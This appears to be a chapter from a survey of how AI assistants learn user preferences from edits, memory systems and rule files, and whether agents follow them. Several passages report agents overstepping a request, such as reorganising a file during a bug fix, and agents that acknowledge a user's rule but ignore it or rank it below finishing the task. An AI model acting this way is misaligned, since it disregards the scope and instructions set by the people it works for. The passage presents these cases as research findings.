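The simulated users in these experiments edited because they had a hidden preference, but real people also edit for other reasons. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?*, Baumler, Bao and colleagues (2026) had 81 people edit AI drafts of personal texts, such as wedding vows and apology letters, until the drafts sounded like them. The participants had supplied the details for each draft, but they reported correcting facts in about 31% of the documents. One replaced "Zoom" with "WhatsApp video call". An assistant that took this as a preference might write "WhatsApp" in later drafts about calls on other platforms.

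Other edits seemed to reflect personal taste, such as changing "assistance" to "help" or "cozy" to "comfortable". Some participants removed flowery phrases, while others added clichés. A few edits introduced what may have been typing errors, and these made the text measurably more like the participant's unassisted writing. If they were errors, an assistant could imitate a user more closely by learning mistakes the user would rather not make.

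Editing moved the drafts towards each person's own style, but they remained closer to AI text than to what the same person wrote alone. The edited drafts were also closer in style to other participants' edited drafts than to the editor's own unassisted writing. Yet participants felt their edited drafts represented them just as well as the texts they had written themselves.

Baumler and colleagues suggest that people may not notice the remaining traces of AI style, or that the automatic measure may detect features people don't care about. The measure also compared texts written for different tasks, which may have exaggerated the gap. Under either explanation, the edited text mixes what the person wanted with what they merely accepted, and supervised fine-tuning would learn both. DPO or a description inferred from the changes would focus more on what the person altered, but would still miss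 any preference they didn't bother to enforce.

Repetition helps to distinguish preferences from factual corrections. A writer who changes "assistance" to "help" in five unrelated letters probably prefers the plainer word, whereas the switch to WhatsApp should appear only where the facts require it. PROSE applies this principle by checking inferred preferences against several texts, although the check added little to the scores on PLUME, where the simulated users had no facts to correct.

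### Whether the approach carries over to code

Code is a harder case, because most edits to it change what the program does. Liang, Bairathi and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Developers Edit AI-Generated Code*, collected 53,614 before-and-after pairs from 1,141 developers who had accepted AI completions in VS Code. A language model sorted the edits by purpose:

| Purpose | Share of edits | Example |
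|---|---|---|
| Changing functionality | 56% | Adding a method or changing the logic |
| Improving quality | 14% | Fixing a syntax error or adding a comment |
| Customising | 10% | Renaming a variable or changing a printed message |
| Removing the completion | 9% | Commenting it out |

Preferences in the strict sense, between equally correct versions, are most likely to appear in the 10% of edits that customise the code and in some of the 14% that improve its quality. Edits that change functionality include repairs, but also ordinary progress, as when a developer builds the next feature on top of a completion that may have been exactly what they wanted at the time. A method like CIPHER would therefore try to infer preferences from many edits that don't reflect any.

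Developers also discard code more readily than they adapt it. They abandoned 31% of completions within 15 minutes, and 21% of first edits removed the completion. Supervised fine-tuning on a deletion would teach the model to write nothing, while DPO could teach it that the code was unwanted but not what would have been better.

Edit distance is a particularly poor measure of the effort a developer spends correcting code. If an agent renames a variable in 12 places and the developer changes it back, the distance is about 12, although an editor can do this with one command. Changing "<" to "<=" may have a distance of only 1, even if the developer spent an hour finding the bug.

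Liang and colleagues also tested whether models can infer a developer's intentions from an edit. They gave each model a completion and the developer's first edit to it, and asked it to predict the final code. The leading models, including GPT-5.2, captured the intentions best, but they often changed too much and undid what the developer had just written.

Training smaller models on the collected edits made their predictions more similar to the actual edits. On 15 problems written by the researchers, similarity rose by 0.32 for customising edits and 0.30 for quality edits, but by only 0.07 for changes in functionality. The gap between these gains was smaller on real edits. This suggests that models can learn recurring habits from other people's edits more easily than what a program should do next. However, the models only had to finish one edit, so the results don't show whether a habit inferred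 from one file would help with the same developer's next file.

With code, unlike prose, an assistant can often tell repairs from changes of style by running the same tests on its own version and the developer's, although tests rarely cover everything a program does.

How often users edit also depends on the tool. Liang and colleagues cite a study of about 1,000 Google developers who, after accepting an AI change, edited the code directly 62% of the time and wrote another prompt 12% of the time. But users of coding agents rarely rewrite code by hand, and they send corrections as messages. An agent that learned only from edits would miss these corrections, which it could save as rules.

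## Storing preferences between sessions

A user's correction on Monday won't affect the agent's work on Tuesday unless the agent has saved it. Memory involves choosing what to save, writing it down, setting its scope, and retrieving, updating and deleting it.

Suppose the Python developer asks an agent to fix a rounding error in an invoicing program. The agent fixes it, but also renames several variables and reorganises the file. The developer replies, "I only wanted the bug fixed. Leave the rest alone." The agent undoes the extra changes and the session ends. The next day, the developer opens a different repository and reports another bug.

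The next step depends on the tool. The table compares Copilot Memory, Claude Code's auto memory and ChatGPT's memory, based on documentation from GitHub, Anthropic (*How Claude remembers your project*) and OpenAI (*Memory in ChatGPT*).

| | Copilot Memory | Claude Code | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it saves | Facts about a repository, and stated or implied personal preferences | Working preferences, corrections, ongoing work and where to find things | Relevant details from chats, files and connected apps |
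| Where an entry applies | One repository, or all of one user's work | By default, one repository on one computer | The user's chats in general |
| What happens to old entries | Deleted after 28 days without use | Kept until the user or the agent changes them | Revised by a background process |
| How to remove an entry | GitHub's settings | Edit or delete a text file | Delete the entry and every source that contains it |

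### Choosing what to save

The assistant could write several notes based on the developer's correction. "The developer wanted this file left alone" is accurate but doesn't help in another repository. "The developer dislikes restructuring" is too broad, and would mislead the assistant when the developer asks for a restructured module. "When fixing a bug, change only what the fix requires" is probably right, although one correction isn't enough to be sure.

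Claude Code saves information that seems likely to be useful in a later conversation and skips anything it can work out from the code. It records feedback that confirms an approach as well as corrections, so it can learn from a developer who says a fix was the right size.

ChatGPT's original memory, launched in 2024, relied on strong cues such as an explicit request to remember something. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes the system that began to replace it in June 2026, in which a background process draws on many past conversations. Such a process can detect that a user has made the same correction in five chats, which isn't possible from a single chat. Codex also writes its memories in the background. According to OpenAI's *Memories*, it waits until a conversation has been idle for a while to avoid summarising unfinished work.

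### Writing the entry and confirming it

Copilot stores evidence with each entry. In an example from GitHub's engineering post of January 2026, one entry records that a version number must match in three files, along with the line to check in each file and what could go wrong if the numbers differ. A personal preference has no line of code to cite, so Copilot may quote the user's words instead. The quotation lets the developer check whether the agent read too much into a remark.

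Asking the user before saving is a more direct safeguard against mistaken inferences. *Copilot Memories* (Houghton, 2026) describes a separate feature in Visual Studio, another Microsoft programming tool, that detects possible preferences in the user's messages, shows the proposed entry and lets the user accept or adjust it. The developer could then limit "dislikes restructuring" to bug fixes. Claude Code instead displays a message such as "Saved 2 memories", and the user has to open the notes to see what they contain.

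An assistant may not follow a preference even if it has saved it correctly. In a comment on Houghton's post, one user reported that they told Copilot to remember to use PowerShell, a Windows command language, but it went back to using commands from another command language.

### Setting the scope

The developer's preference for small fixes is personal. If Copilot stored it as a repository fact, it would affect everyone who uses Copilot Memory there.

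With Claude Code's default settings, Monday's note would not load on Tuesday, because the developer has moved to another repository. It also would not load in the same repository on a different computer. The developer can solve the first problem by asking the agent to add the rule to the personal CLAUDE.md file instead.

Copilot applies a user's personal preferences across repositories, but ties them to whoever pays for the licence. A developer who has one licence from an employer and another for personal projects may have to teach Copilot the same preference twice. This separation helps keep information from work out of personal projects. Copilot's code review feature doesn't use personal preferences, so it should review two developers' changes to the same project using the same stored conventions.

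### Retrieving an entry and checking it

In the system GitHub described in January, Copilot added a repository's most recent entries to the prompt at the start of each session. It could therefore leave out an older entry and include a newer but less relevant one. GitHub planned to add search and to give some entries priority.

Claude Code loads an index with one line per note, up to 200 lines or 25 kilobytes. The details are in separate files, which the agent opens when they seem relevant. An index line that reads "keep bug fixes small" would be useful even if the agent didn't open the file, unlike one that reads "feedback on bug fixes".

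If Copilot's agent finds that a stored fact about a repository contradicts the code it cites, the agent can store a corrected version. GitHub tested this by adding false entries that cited irrelevant or nonexistent code. The agents found the contradictions and corrected the entries in every test case.

Xu and Wu's agents, by contrast, usually followed an outdated instruction file even when the code contradicted it. One likely reason is that Copilot explicitly prompts its agents to verify each entry. GitHub's false entries were also fairly easy to catch, since their citations didn't support them. A misleading entry that cited relevant code would be a harder test.

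GitHub also compared agents with and without memory in real use. Developers merged 90% of the coding agent's pull requests (proposed changes) when it had memory, compared with 83% when it didn't. Feedback on code review comments was positive 77% of the time with memory and 75% without. Both differences were very unlikely to be due to chance.

These results are good evidence that remembering facts about a repository helps, but not that remembering personal preferences does, because GitHub didn't add that feature until May 2026. The documentation states only that Copilot "uses its best judgment" to decide whether a preference still applies.

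### When a stored preference goes out of date

Suppose the developer joins a new team and starts to prefer tidying the surrounding code when fixing a bug. Nothing in the old repositories would contradict the saved preference for small fixes.

Copilot removes entries it hasn't used for 28 days, whether or not they are still correct. If a developer fixes bugs every week, an outdated preference about bug fixes may remain because Copilot resets its timer with each use. A preference about the format of annual release notes would expire long before the next release, even if it was still correct. Claude Code keeps notes indefinitely, so it doesn't lose preferences that are rarely used. It also records when it last changed each note, so the agent can see that a preference is a year old.

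ChatGPT's background process revises memories as time passes. In OpenAI's example, "You're going to Singapore in July" becomes "You went to Singapore in July 2026" after the trip. Under the earlier system, memories often became stale or contradicted one another, according to an OpenAI statement quoted in Thurrott's *OpenAI is improving how ChatGPT's memory works*.

razomua.media's *ChatGPT Now "Dreams" in the Background* gives the results of OpenAI's internal tests. The new system raised the score for following preferences from 55.3% to 71.3%, and the score for staying current from 52.2% to 75.1%. The second test may have little to do with preferences. A trip has an end date, but the assistant has to notice a change in taste from what the user says or does.

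Automatic revision also gives users less control over the exact wording. In the OpenAI forum thread *Memory Summary should not replace Saved Memories*, one user described the old list as a "lightweight configuration layer" and found its replacement disruptive. OpenAI lets some users switch back to the list. An instruction file or custom instruction is safer than either kind of memory for a rule that must keep its wording.

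### Deletion and privacy

Asking an assistant to forget something often doesn't delete it. According to VS Code's documentation, Copilot only gives the entry a negative vote, and the user has to delete it permanently in GitHub's settings. Turning off Copilot Memory for a repository also leaves existing facts in storage, according to GitHub's *Copilot Memory has more controls for deletion, scope, and the Copilot CLI* (2026).

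ChatGPT's "Don't mention this again" option reduces references to a piece of information but keeps its source. To remove the information from memory, the user has to delete the saved entry, the original chat and any other source, such as a file or a connected e-mail account. OpenAI may keep logs of deleted saved memories for up to 30 days.

Users can inspect what these assistants remember, but they may not see all of it. ChatGPT's memory summary leaves out some details, and the list of sources below a personalised answer may not include everything that influenced it. Claude Code's notes are ordinary text files on the user's computer, so they are easier to read in full.

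A stored preference can reveal more than the user expects, especially if it includes a quotation such as "Keep this fix small, the client is already threatening to leave." On Copilot's business plans, administrators can view and delete employees' personal preferences. They can also export them for auditing, according to GitHub's *Copilot Memory supports user preferences for Business, Enterprise* (2026). An administrator has to enable the feature first, and employees can opt out. On individual plans, the feature has been on by default since March 2026.

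OpenAI may use chats and memories from personal ChatGPT accounts to improve its models unless the user turns this off. By default, it doesn't train on content from business accounts. Codex's memory is off until the user enables it, and the software removes secrets such as passwords from the memories it generates. OpenAI's *Chronicle* describes an optional feature that builds memories from captures of the user's screen. The feature could pick up preferences the user never mentions to the agent, but also any private messages visible on the screen.

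### A second agent that models the user

In most of these tools, the agent that writes the code also has to interpret what it remembers about the user. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ToM-SWE*, give the second job to a separate agent. "ToM" stands for theory of mind, the ability to work out what someone else wants or believes. The agent keeps three layers of memory:

1. The complete record of each past session.
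2. An analysis of each session, covering what the user was trying to do, how they communicated and which coding preferences they showed.
3. An overall profile that combines the patterns from all sessions.

For the Python developer, the first layer would contain Monday's whole conversation. The second might record that the developer wanted a rounding error fixed and objected to the renamed variables. After several similar sessions, the third might record that the developer prefers minimal edits.

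During a session, the coding agent can call "consult_tom" with a question and the conversation so far. The user-modelling agent already has the overall profile in its input and can search the other two layers before it answers. It also gives a confidence score. When the session ends, the coding agent calls "update_memory", and the user-modelling agent analyses the session and revises the profile.

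To test this, Zhou and colleagues built Stateful SWE-bench from 453 sessions that developers agreed to share. They derived 15 user profiles and gave each a history of 20 sessions. They paired the profiles with 500 real bug reports, which they rewrote as vague requests. GPT-5 simulated the users. Some would answer only one question, and others refused to answer any after the work began.

With Claude Sonnet 4 as the coding model, the agent solved 59.7% of the tasks when it could consult the user-modelling agent and 18.1% when it couldn't, according to the results section of the paper's February 2026 version. Its introduction gives 57.4% and 13.5%.

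The score counts only passed tests. Much of the gain may come from learning how to get information from each user, for example by asking the most important question first. GPT-5 had also rewritten the users' messages in the histories to fit their profiles more closely, which probably made the preferences easier to detect than in real conversations.

The other benchmark, Ambig-SWE, has vague bug reports but no earlier sessions. The user-modelling agent still raised the success rate from 51.9% to 63.4%. That improvement can't come from long-term memory, so some of the benefit must come from having a second agent infer what the user means.

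Retrieving old conversations was less useful than using the user-modelling agent. On the stateful benchmark, simulated users rated the agent 2.57 out of 5 without help, 3.09 when it could search past sessions and 3.62 with the user-modelling agent. For an agent based on the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet, searching past sessions reduced the success rate from 18.7% to 14.4%. In a smaller test of 100 tasks, a single agent that did both jobs solved 27%.

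The second agent added about 17 cents to an average session cost of $1.08. Its memory raises more privacy concerns than a short list of preferences, because it keeps whole conversations and its analyses include the user's emotional state. Zhou and colleagues recommend getting explicit consent, keeping the data only briefly and letting users control its deletion. They also suggest storing the memory on the user's device, even if the coding agent runs elsewhere.

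### What an 86% acceptance rate means

Zhou and colleagues also had 17 professional developers use the system in their own work for three weeks. In 209 sessions, it made 174 suggestions about what the developer probably wanted, such as "keep your code edit minimal". The developers accepted 74.1% of them outright and marked another 12.1% as almost right.

The result shows that developers usually found the suggestions reasonable when they read them, which suggests that the system rarely misjudged them badly enough for them to object. But many developers would accept "keep your code edit minimal" from a system that knew nothing about them. A fairer test of memory would mix in suggestions based on another developer's profile and check whether people rejected those more often.

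The study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether the suggestions improved the code or saved time, and the researchers make no claim about productivity. For privacy reasons, they didn't collect participants' code or conversations. The figure also excludes cases where the coding agent should have consulted the user-modelling agent but didn't.

Accepted suggestions typically had confidence scores of 90% to 95%, while rejected ones often had lower scores, such as 70%. An assistant could use this difference to decide when to ask the developer before acting on a remembered preference.

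### Training a model to take better notes

An assistant can also learn to write more useful memories. *MultiSessionCollab* tests this with 100 simulated users, each with three preferences about how an assistant should communicate. One user might want bullet points, a summary at the end and no small talk. Each user works through 20 problems from each of five sets, one problem per session. The problems cover mathematics, logic, general knowledge and medicine.

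The user keeps a draft answer that the assistant can't see. If a response violates a preference, the user complains and refuses to update the draft, even if the response was helpful. After each session, the assistant reviews the conversation and rewrites its notes on the user. It receives all the notes at the start of the next session, and a language model picks out the relevant ones at each turn.

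To train a model to take notes, the researchers had it write several sets of notes on the same conversation. An LLM judge scored each set on how fully it covered the user's complaints and whether it invented preferences, and these scores were the reward for reinforcement learning. The table shows the share of problems solved and the average number of complaints per session.

| Model | No memory | Memory | Memory after training |
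|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 41.8%, 2.98 complaints | 46.4%, 1.96 complaints | Not trained |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 34.0%, 2.63 complaints | 35.5%, 2.11 complaints | 36.8%, 1.85 complaints |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 36.2%, 2.67 complaints | 35.2%, 2.62 complaints | 39.6%, 2.01 complaints |

Memory barely helped the smallest model until that model learned to take better notes. The content of the notes also affected the largest model's results. With Mem0, an existing memory system that tended to save facts from the conversation, the largest model solved 43.3% of the problems and received 2.19 complaints per session. Most of the improvement from memory came in the first five sessions.

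The benchmark's rules partly account for the higher success rates. Each complaint uses one of at most ten turns, so an assistant that avoids complaints has more turns left to solve the problem. Real users, however, can often take what they need from a badly formatted answer. The simulated users also state their preferences openly and never change them, so the benchmark doesn't test how well memory handles subtle hints or outdated preferences.

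Assistants given the exact preferences at the start did about as well as those that had to learn them. The assistants with memory still received roughly two complaints per session, so many of the remaining failures were probably failures to follow preferences they already knew.

The benchmark includes no coding because the simulated users didn't behave reliably on tasks that complex. A study with 19 people did include coding and writing. Participants adopted preferences chosen for the study and completed three sessions with each assistant. By the third coding session, the median conversation took six turns with memory and ten without. When the sessions mixed coding, writing and mathematics, the median was four turns with memory and eight without.

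Participants found the assistant with memory more personal, but less so when the type of task changed between sessions. They also noticed that the assistant followed a preference better when they repeated it during the session than when the assistant had only its notes.

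## Whether stored preferences change later behaviour

A saved preference is useful only if the agent follows it in later work and doing so benefits the user. An agent can read a good rule and ignore it, or follow a rule perfectly and still produce work that scores no higher on any general measure of quality.

### When agents know a rule and still break it

In *TellOnce*, Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested whether coding agents follow preferences that a user has already expressed. They collected 32 long transcripts of one person's work with coding agents over about two months, and found 142 cases in which an agent's behaviour conflicted with a correction from the user. They turned 19 of these into new tasks with 29 checks, such as whether the agent removes its temporary files before finishing. The tasks didn't mention the preferences, so the agent could learn about them only from rules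 or memories based on the other 123 cases.

Six models attempted the tasks under five conditions.

| What the agent received | Checks passed |
|---|---|
| No rules | 31.6% |
| All 29 rules in ordinary language | 55.0% |
| Up to five memories retrieved by Mem0 | 42.5% |
| Only the rules relevant to the task | 54.0% |
| The relevant rules, plus a checker with explicit criteria | 70.1% |

Agents passed almost a third of the checks without any rules, presumably because some of the user's preferences match what models do anyway. Written rules eliminated about a third of the remaining failures, and rules with a checker eliminated more than half. Removing irrelevant rules made almost no difference, so the length of the list doesn't explain the failures. Some agents acknowledged the correction or repeated the rule in their plan but didn't apply it to the finished work. Others treated it as less important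 than completing the task. Zhou and colleagues call this difference between having a preference available and acting on it the access–compliance gap.

The Mem0 result doesn't separate failures to retrieve the right memory from failures to follow it. The last condition adds a statement of when each rule applies, criteria for judging success and a checker that uses them. These were added together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. All the preferences came from one user, and another person's might be easier or harder to follow.

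Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Why Bother Me Again?*, found a similar gap in personal assistants that handle everyday tasks such as messages and scheduling. They told each assistant exactly how a simulated user wanted it to behave, and it almost always selected the right setting. For 25 of the 30 settings, 95% of the responses that made the right selection also followed the preference well.

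The other five settings, which included short replies and hidden reasoning, were harder. Telling the assistant the preference raised correct selections from 33% to 96%, but the share of responses that followed the preference well rose only from 24% to 59%. For example, one assistant chose to hide its reasoning but then gave three reasons for its answer.

### Turning a correction into a tested check

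The TellOnce system tries to close this gap without retraining the agent's model. In one of the paper's examples, a user tells the agent, "In this project, preserve comments explaining why a workaround is needed." The system processes the message as follows:

1. **Detect a correction.** A language model reads the message alone and decides whether it might contain something worth learning. If in doubt, it continues.
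2. **Interpret it.** The model reads the recent conversation to work out what the user rejected and what was acceptable. It has to support its interpretation with exact quotations from the user.
3. **Set the scope.** "In this project" limits the rule to one project. If the user had written "for this refactor only", the system would have stored nothing. It also stores nothing if the scope is still unclear after another search of the conversation.
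4. **Compare it with existing rules.** The system can reuse, revise or replace an old rule, or add a new one. It removes a requirement only if the user explicitly withdraws it.
5. **Write a check.** The check specifies when the rule applies, what evidence it needs and what counts as a violation. Here it needs the original comment and the edited file. A reworded comment passes if it still explains the workaround, while a file that keeps the workaround but loses the explanation fails.
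6. **Test the check.** The system writes three to nine example cases. A separate model call labels them without seeing the expected answers, and the system then runs the check on each case. It activates the check only if every result agrees, after up to three rounds of revision.
7. **Apply the rule.** In later tasks, the system selects the relevant rules and shows them to the agent. It can check an action before it happens, a file after it changes, and a reply before the user sees it. If it finds a violation, it can block an action or request a revision, up to three times per user message.

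Ordinary code can check simple rules such as a word limit, but checking rules that require interpretation, such as the Python developer's preference for small bug fixes, takes a language model. If the system can't produce a reliable check, it keeps a clear rule as written advice and leaves an ambiguous one inactive.

In a separate test, the system was good at deciding what to save. It stored 113 of 120 instructions meant to last and none of the 48 that applied only to the current task. It was less able to check whether rules were followed. Of 31 rules, 19 couldn't be verified from what the system could observe, and it correctly wrote no checks for them. For 8 of the other 12, it wrote a check that passed validation, so the agent would have had only written advice for most of the 31 rules.

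### Which of the results involve coding

In the main experiments, three simulated users corrected agents during a set of learning tasks. Zhou and colleagues then froze what each memory system had learned and gave the agents new tasks without further corrections. In ClawArena, agents answer questions and work with files as new information arrives. The part of MemoryArena used here consists of planning group trips. Neither benchmark involves programming in a software repository.

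The table shows the percentage of questions on which the agent violated at least one preference. PGMem is a memory system that stores information about the user as a graph.

| Test and model | No memory | Mem0 | PGMem | TellOnce's rules without checks | Full TellOnce |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClawArena, GPT-5.6 Luna | 99.8 | 83.1 | 73.6 | 49.8 | 34.7 |
| ClawArena, GPT-5.6 Sol | 100.0 | 93.0 | 81.5 | 55.5 | 39.2 |
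| ClawArena, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.8 | 96.1 | 88.1 | 84.7 | 68.8 |
| Travel planning, GPT-5.6 Luna | 56.5 | 53.6 | 36.5 | 14.3 | 13.6 |
| Travel planning, GPT-5.6 Sol | 56.2 | 47.5 | 15.6 | 14.1 | 12.6 |
| Travel planning, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37.8 | 33.8 | 32.7 | 17.2 | 14.5 |

TellOnce's written rules did better than both memory systems in every comparison, so much of its advantage comes from turning a correction into a clear rule. Checks and revisions reduced violations by another 15 to 16 percentage points on ClawArena, but by less than three on travel planning. The results varied considerably among the three simulated users, and Zhou and colleagues did not give the systems equal computation.

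Following more preferences didn't make the answers more correct. With GPT-5.6 Luna on ClawArena, preference violations fell from 99.8% to 34.7%, while the task score went from 77.4% to 77.2%. In all six comparisons, TellOnce's task score was within about 1.6 points of the best alternative.

A third benchmark, SWE-Together, does involve programming in repositories, but it doesn't measure personal preferences. Its simulated user supplies missing information and points out problems with the solution. After learning from 60 tasks, TellOnce improved the quality of the first attempt at 49 new tasks from 36.4 to 38.2 with GPT-5.6 Luna and from 37.0 to 38.6 with GPT-5.6 Sol. By the end of the conversation, Luna scored 58.2 with TellOnce and 57.6 without it, while Sol scored 68.2 with it and 62.8 without it. The only comparison was with an agent that remembered nothing between tasks, so simpler notes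 might have helped as much.

This leaves the 19-task diagnostic as the paper's only direct test of whether coding agents follow a user's preferences.

### Personal, borrowed and pooled instructions

Huang, Du and Lan (2026), in *Do Personalized Skills Help Coding Agents?*, tested whether personal instructions improve the work itself. They put the instructions in a "skill", a text file that the agent reads before it starts. They selected 206 public *SWE-chat* sessions that they could replay, from 13 developers. They used about 80% of each developer's sessions to write the skill and kept the rest for testing, which gave 42 test tasks. They did this for five random splits, giving 210 replays per condition.

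A script looked for patterns in how each developer communicated, worked and responded to the agent. A language model then revised the draft, instructed to keep only rules supported by messages from at least two sessions. The skill had to describe how the developer worked without mentioning particular projects.

In each replay, the agent started with the repository as it was before the original session and received the developer's first message. A simulated developer pointed out any request the agent had missed, for up to six turns in total. An LLM judge then scored the replay from 0 to 100.

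| Skill | Average score | Change from no skill | Replays with a follow-up request |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.27 | | 24.76% |
| The developer's own | 67.64 | +2.37 (p = 0.084) | 30.95% |
| Another developer's | 67.75 | +2.48 | 27.62% |
| Pooled across all developers | 68.38 | +3.11 (p = 0.003) | 30.00% |

The pooled skill improved significantly on no skill, while the developer's own skill did not. The direct comparison between the two was far from significant (p = 0.392), so this doesn't establish that pooled skills are better than personal ones. The developer's own skill also had no detectable advantage over a stranger's (p = 0.838). When Huang and colleagues excluded the developer's own sessions from the pool, the score barely changed, at 68.37.

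Even the result for the pooled skill is less certain than its p-value suggests, because the test treats the five splits as independent when they all reuse the same 206 sessions. Huang and colleagues also tried personal skills with eight pairs of models, in which one model wrote the skill and the other used it. The average score improved for six pairs, but only one improvement was statistically significant.

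Personal skills didn't reliably reduce follow-up requests either. The follow-up rate rose in four of the eight combinations and fell in the other four.

### When a developer's own history helped

For one of the five splits, Huang and colleagues counted how many of the sessions used to write a developer's skill were related to each test task. The table shows how many points higher or lower the developer's own skill scored than each alternative.

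| Related sessions | Test tasks | Against the pooled skill | Against another developer's | Against no skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 or more | 12 | +5.67 | +8.92 | +10.17 |
| 3–5 | 11 | −7.20 | +0.20 | +0.10 |
| 1–2 | 16 | −3.81 | −1.38 | 0.00 |
| None | 3 | −8.00 | +15.00 | −6.33 |

The developer's own skill beat all three alternatives only when there were at least six related sessions. An assistant plausibly needs several examples to recognise a preference, but this comparison used 12 tasks from a single split, so a few unusual tasks could account for the result. The splits were also random, not chronological, so some of the related sessions may have taken place after the test task, and a real assistant couldn't have learned from those.

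A skill based on many related sessions might also help because it suits that kind of work, whoever is doing it. *Not Your Diary, Just Your Topic* (Romanova, Kiselev and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this problem with a model that categorises news articles using a user's past articles. For users not seen in training, substituting a random person's history reduced accuracy by 7.9 percentage points. Substituting the history of someone with similar articles reduced it by only 0.65 points, which could be due to chance.

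Sorting articles is very different from programming, but the same comparison would be useful for coding skills. If a skill from another developer who does similar work helped just as much, the benefit would not depend on knowing the individual.

### Why general advice can match personal advice

All three kinds of skill made agents test their work more. Agents reported successful validation in 43.1% of runs without a skill, 58.9% with the developer's own skill, 54.1% with another developer's and 57.4% with the pooled skill. Advice to run the relevant tests can improve almost anyone's code, so it doesn't matter much whose sessions the advice came from.

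The pooled skill was also longer, with 25 rules compared with an average of about 14 in a personal skill, so it was more likely to include something useful for any given task. Personal rules may have had fewer chances to help, since about 65% of them were unique to one developer, at least in their wording. The pooled skill improved the average score for 11 of the 13 developers, compared with six for personal skills.

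Inaccurate rules probably aren't the main explanation. Two computer science students compared 91 claims from personal skills with the developers' sessions, and each found at least weak support for about 87% of them. Some of the improvement may come from the agent doing more work, since it used about 35% more tokens with a personal skill than without one, and 46% more with the pooled skill.

### Why better compliance may not raise a task score

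The two coding studies are compatible because they measured different outcomes. Zhou and colleagues measured whether the agent followed the user's preferences, while Huang and colleagues mainly measured whether it completed the task. Huang and colleagues also left personal style preferences out of the task summary that the simulated developer and the judge received.

The simulated developer would therefore accept a reorganised file that met every request in the summary, even if the real developer had wanted a small fix. The judge was told to consider whether changes were minimal, but it applied this standard to every developer, including those who might welcome some tidying, so the score could miss much of the benefit of a personal skill.

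Huang and colleagues also didn't measure how often agents followed the skills. A useful rule that the agent ignored would have the same effect on the score as a useless rule. The *TellOnce* diagnostic suggests that agents ignore many written rules, so checks might have made the personal skills more effective.

Zhou and colleagues didn't compare a user's own rules with another person's or with pooled ones. Many developers would want temporary files removed, for example, so a general rule might work just as well. The researchers also didn't ask real users whether better compliance was worth any extra waiting.

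Following a user's preferences can raise a task score if the test is designed to reward it. In *MultiSessionCollab*, for example, simulated users wouldn't use an answer that violated their preferences.

Following a preference can also make an answer worse. In *Remembered as Brief*, Cahyono (2026) gave five models questions about everyday decisions, with and without a saved note that the user "prefers short, simple answers". With the note, the share of answers that omitted critical information rose for every model, from 16% to 64% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and from 4% to 12% for GPT-6 Luna. Most of these answers gave no sign that anything was missing.

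Short answers could still be complete. When asked where to put a generator, Gemini included the safety warning about distance in a 23-word reply. In another experiment, Cahyono had models list the essential points before they saw the user's profile. For four of the five models, this restored more of the missing information than an instruction not to leave out anything important. The questions covered topics such as health and money, not code or document drafting, but an assistant could similarly omit an important qualification for a writer who prefers short summaries.

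Huang and colleagues suggest combining general guidance relevant to the task with a few personal preferences, though they haven't tested this. An assistant that did so could get the benefit of routine testing from the general guidance and use the personal preferences for choices on which developers differ.

### The closest parallel in writing

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning What to Keep*, found something similar with five kinds of writing, including e-mails, reviews and research abstracts. They compared fixed general instructions with instructions the model updated after simulated feedback. They also trained models to separate lasting preferences from corrections that applied to only one text. The table shows average scores out of 100 for three small models.

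| Model | No skill | General skill | Updated from feedback, no training | Trained to choose what to keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 70.38 | 73.82 | 71.25 | 81.96 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 73.11 | 74.51 | 72.49 | 84.02 |
| Qwen3-4B | 77.02 | 77.17 | 76.69 | 87.29 |

Before training, the general instructions beat the personal ones for all three models, although by less than half a point for the largest. The score mostly measures the user's habits, including text length, how often the writer uses words such as "I" and "we", and one distinctive feature such as contractions. The result therefore can't be explained by a score that ignores personal taste, as it might be in the coding study. The score also penalises details that the model wrongly carries over from earlier texts. One possible explanation is that an untrained model saves some one-off corrections as lasting preferences.

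The trained models did much better, and most of the improvement came from training them to write better responses. Models trained only to do this scored 79.97, 82.20 and 85.47, and also training them to choose which preferences to keep added about two points.

The general instructions in this experiment were fixed in advance, not pooled from other writers, and the model could also see five of the user's past texts. The study therefore has no direct equivalent of the pooled coding skill, and it does not show whether one writer's instructions would work as well for another.

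## Training models on users' reactions

Instruction files, memories and skills change what a model reads. A company that runs an assistant can also change the model itself by training it with reinforcement learning, using rewards based on users' reactions. The company can learn from far more reactions than one person could supply, but it has to decide how much an acceptance, a deletion or a complaint should count toward the reward.

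### How Cursor Tab learns when to stay silent

Tab, Cursor's inline completion feature, predicts the user's next edit whenever they type or move the cursor. It handles more than 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describe how Cursor trained it in 2025 to make fewer unwanted suggestions. Copilot's early filter was a separate small model, but Cursor built the decision into the completion model by giving it a reward. In a simplified version, the reward is:

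- +0.75 if the user accepts the suggestion
- −0.25 if the user rejects it
- 0 if the model shows nothing

If the user will accept a suggestion with probability *p*, the expected reward for showing it is

0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25

The average reward for showing a suggestion is positive only when *p*, its chance of being accepted, is above 25%. A suggestion with a 40% chance earns 0.15 on average. One with a 10% chance loses 0.15, so the model does better by not showing it. Cursor could set any other threshold τ by using a reward of 1 − τ for accepted suggestions and −τ for rejected ones. The real reward also depends on the size of the suggestion and on whether the model can jump to another part of the code and suggest more there.

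Nobody tells the model what *p* is. Cursor uses a policy gradient method, which adjusts the model's weights according to the rewards its actions earn. Let π(*a* | *s*) be the probability that the model takes action *a*, such as showing a particular suggestion, when the user's code is in state *s*. If *R*(*s*, *a*) is the reward and θ stands for the weights, then

∇_θ E[*R*(*s*, *a*)] = E[*R*(*s*, *a*) · ∇_θ log π(*a* | *s*)]

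The left side is the change in the weights that would raise the average reward fastest. Cursor can estimate the right side from its logs. For each suggestion, it calculates the change in the weights that would make the suggestion more likely, then multiplies that change by the reward. An acceptance therefore makes similar suggestions more likely, while a rejection makes them less likely but has a third of the effect. The two effects cancel out when users accept exactly one in four suggestions.

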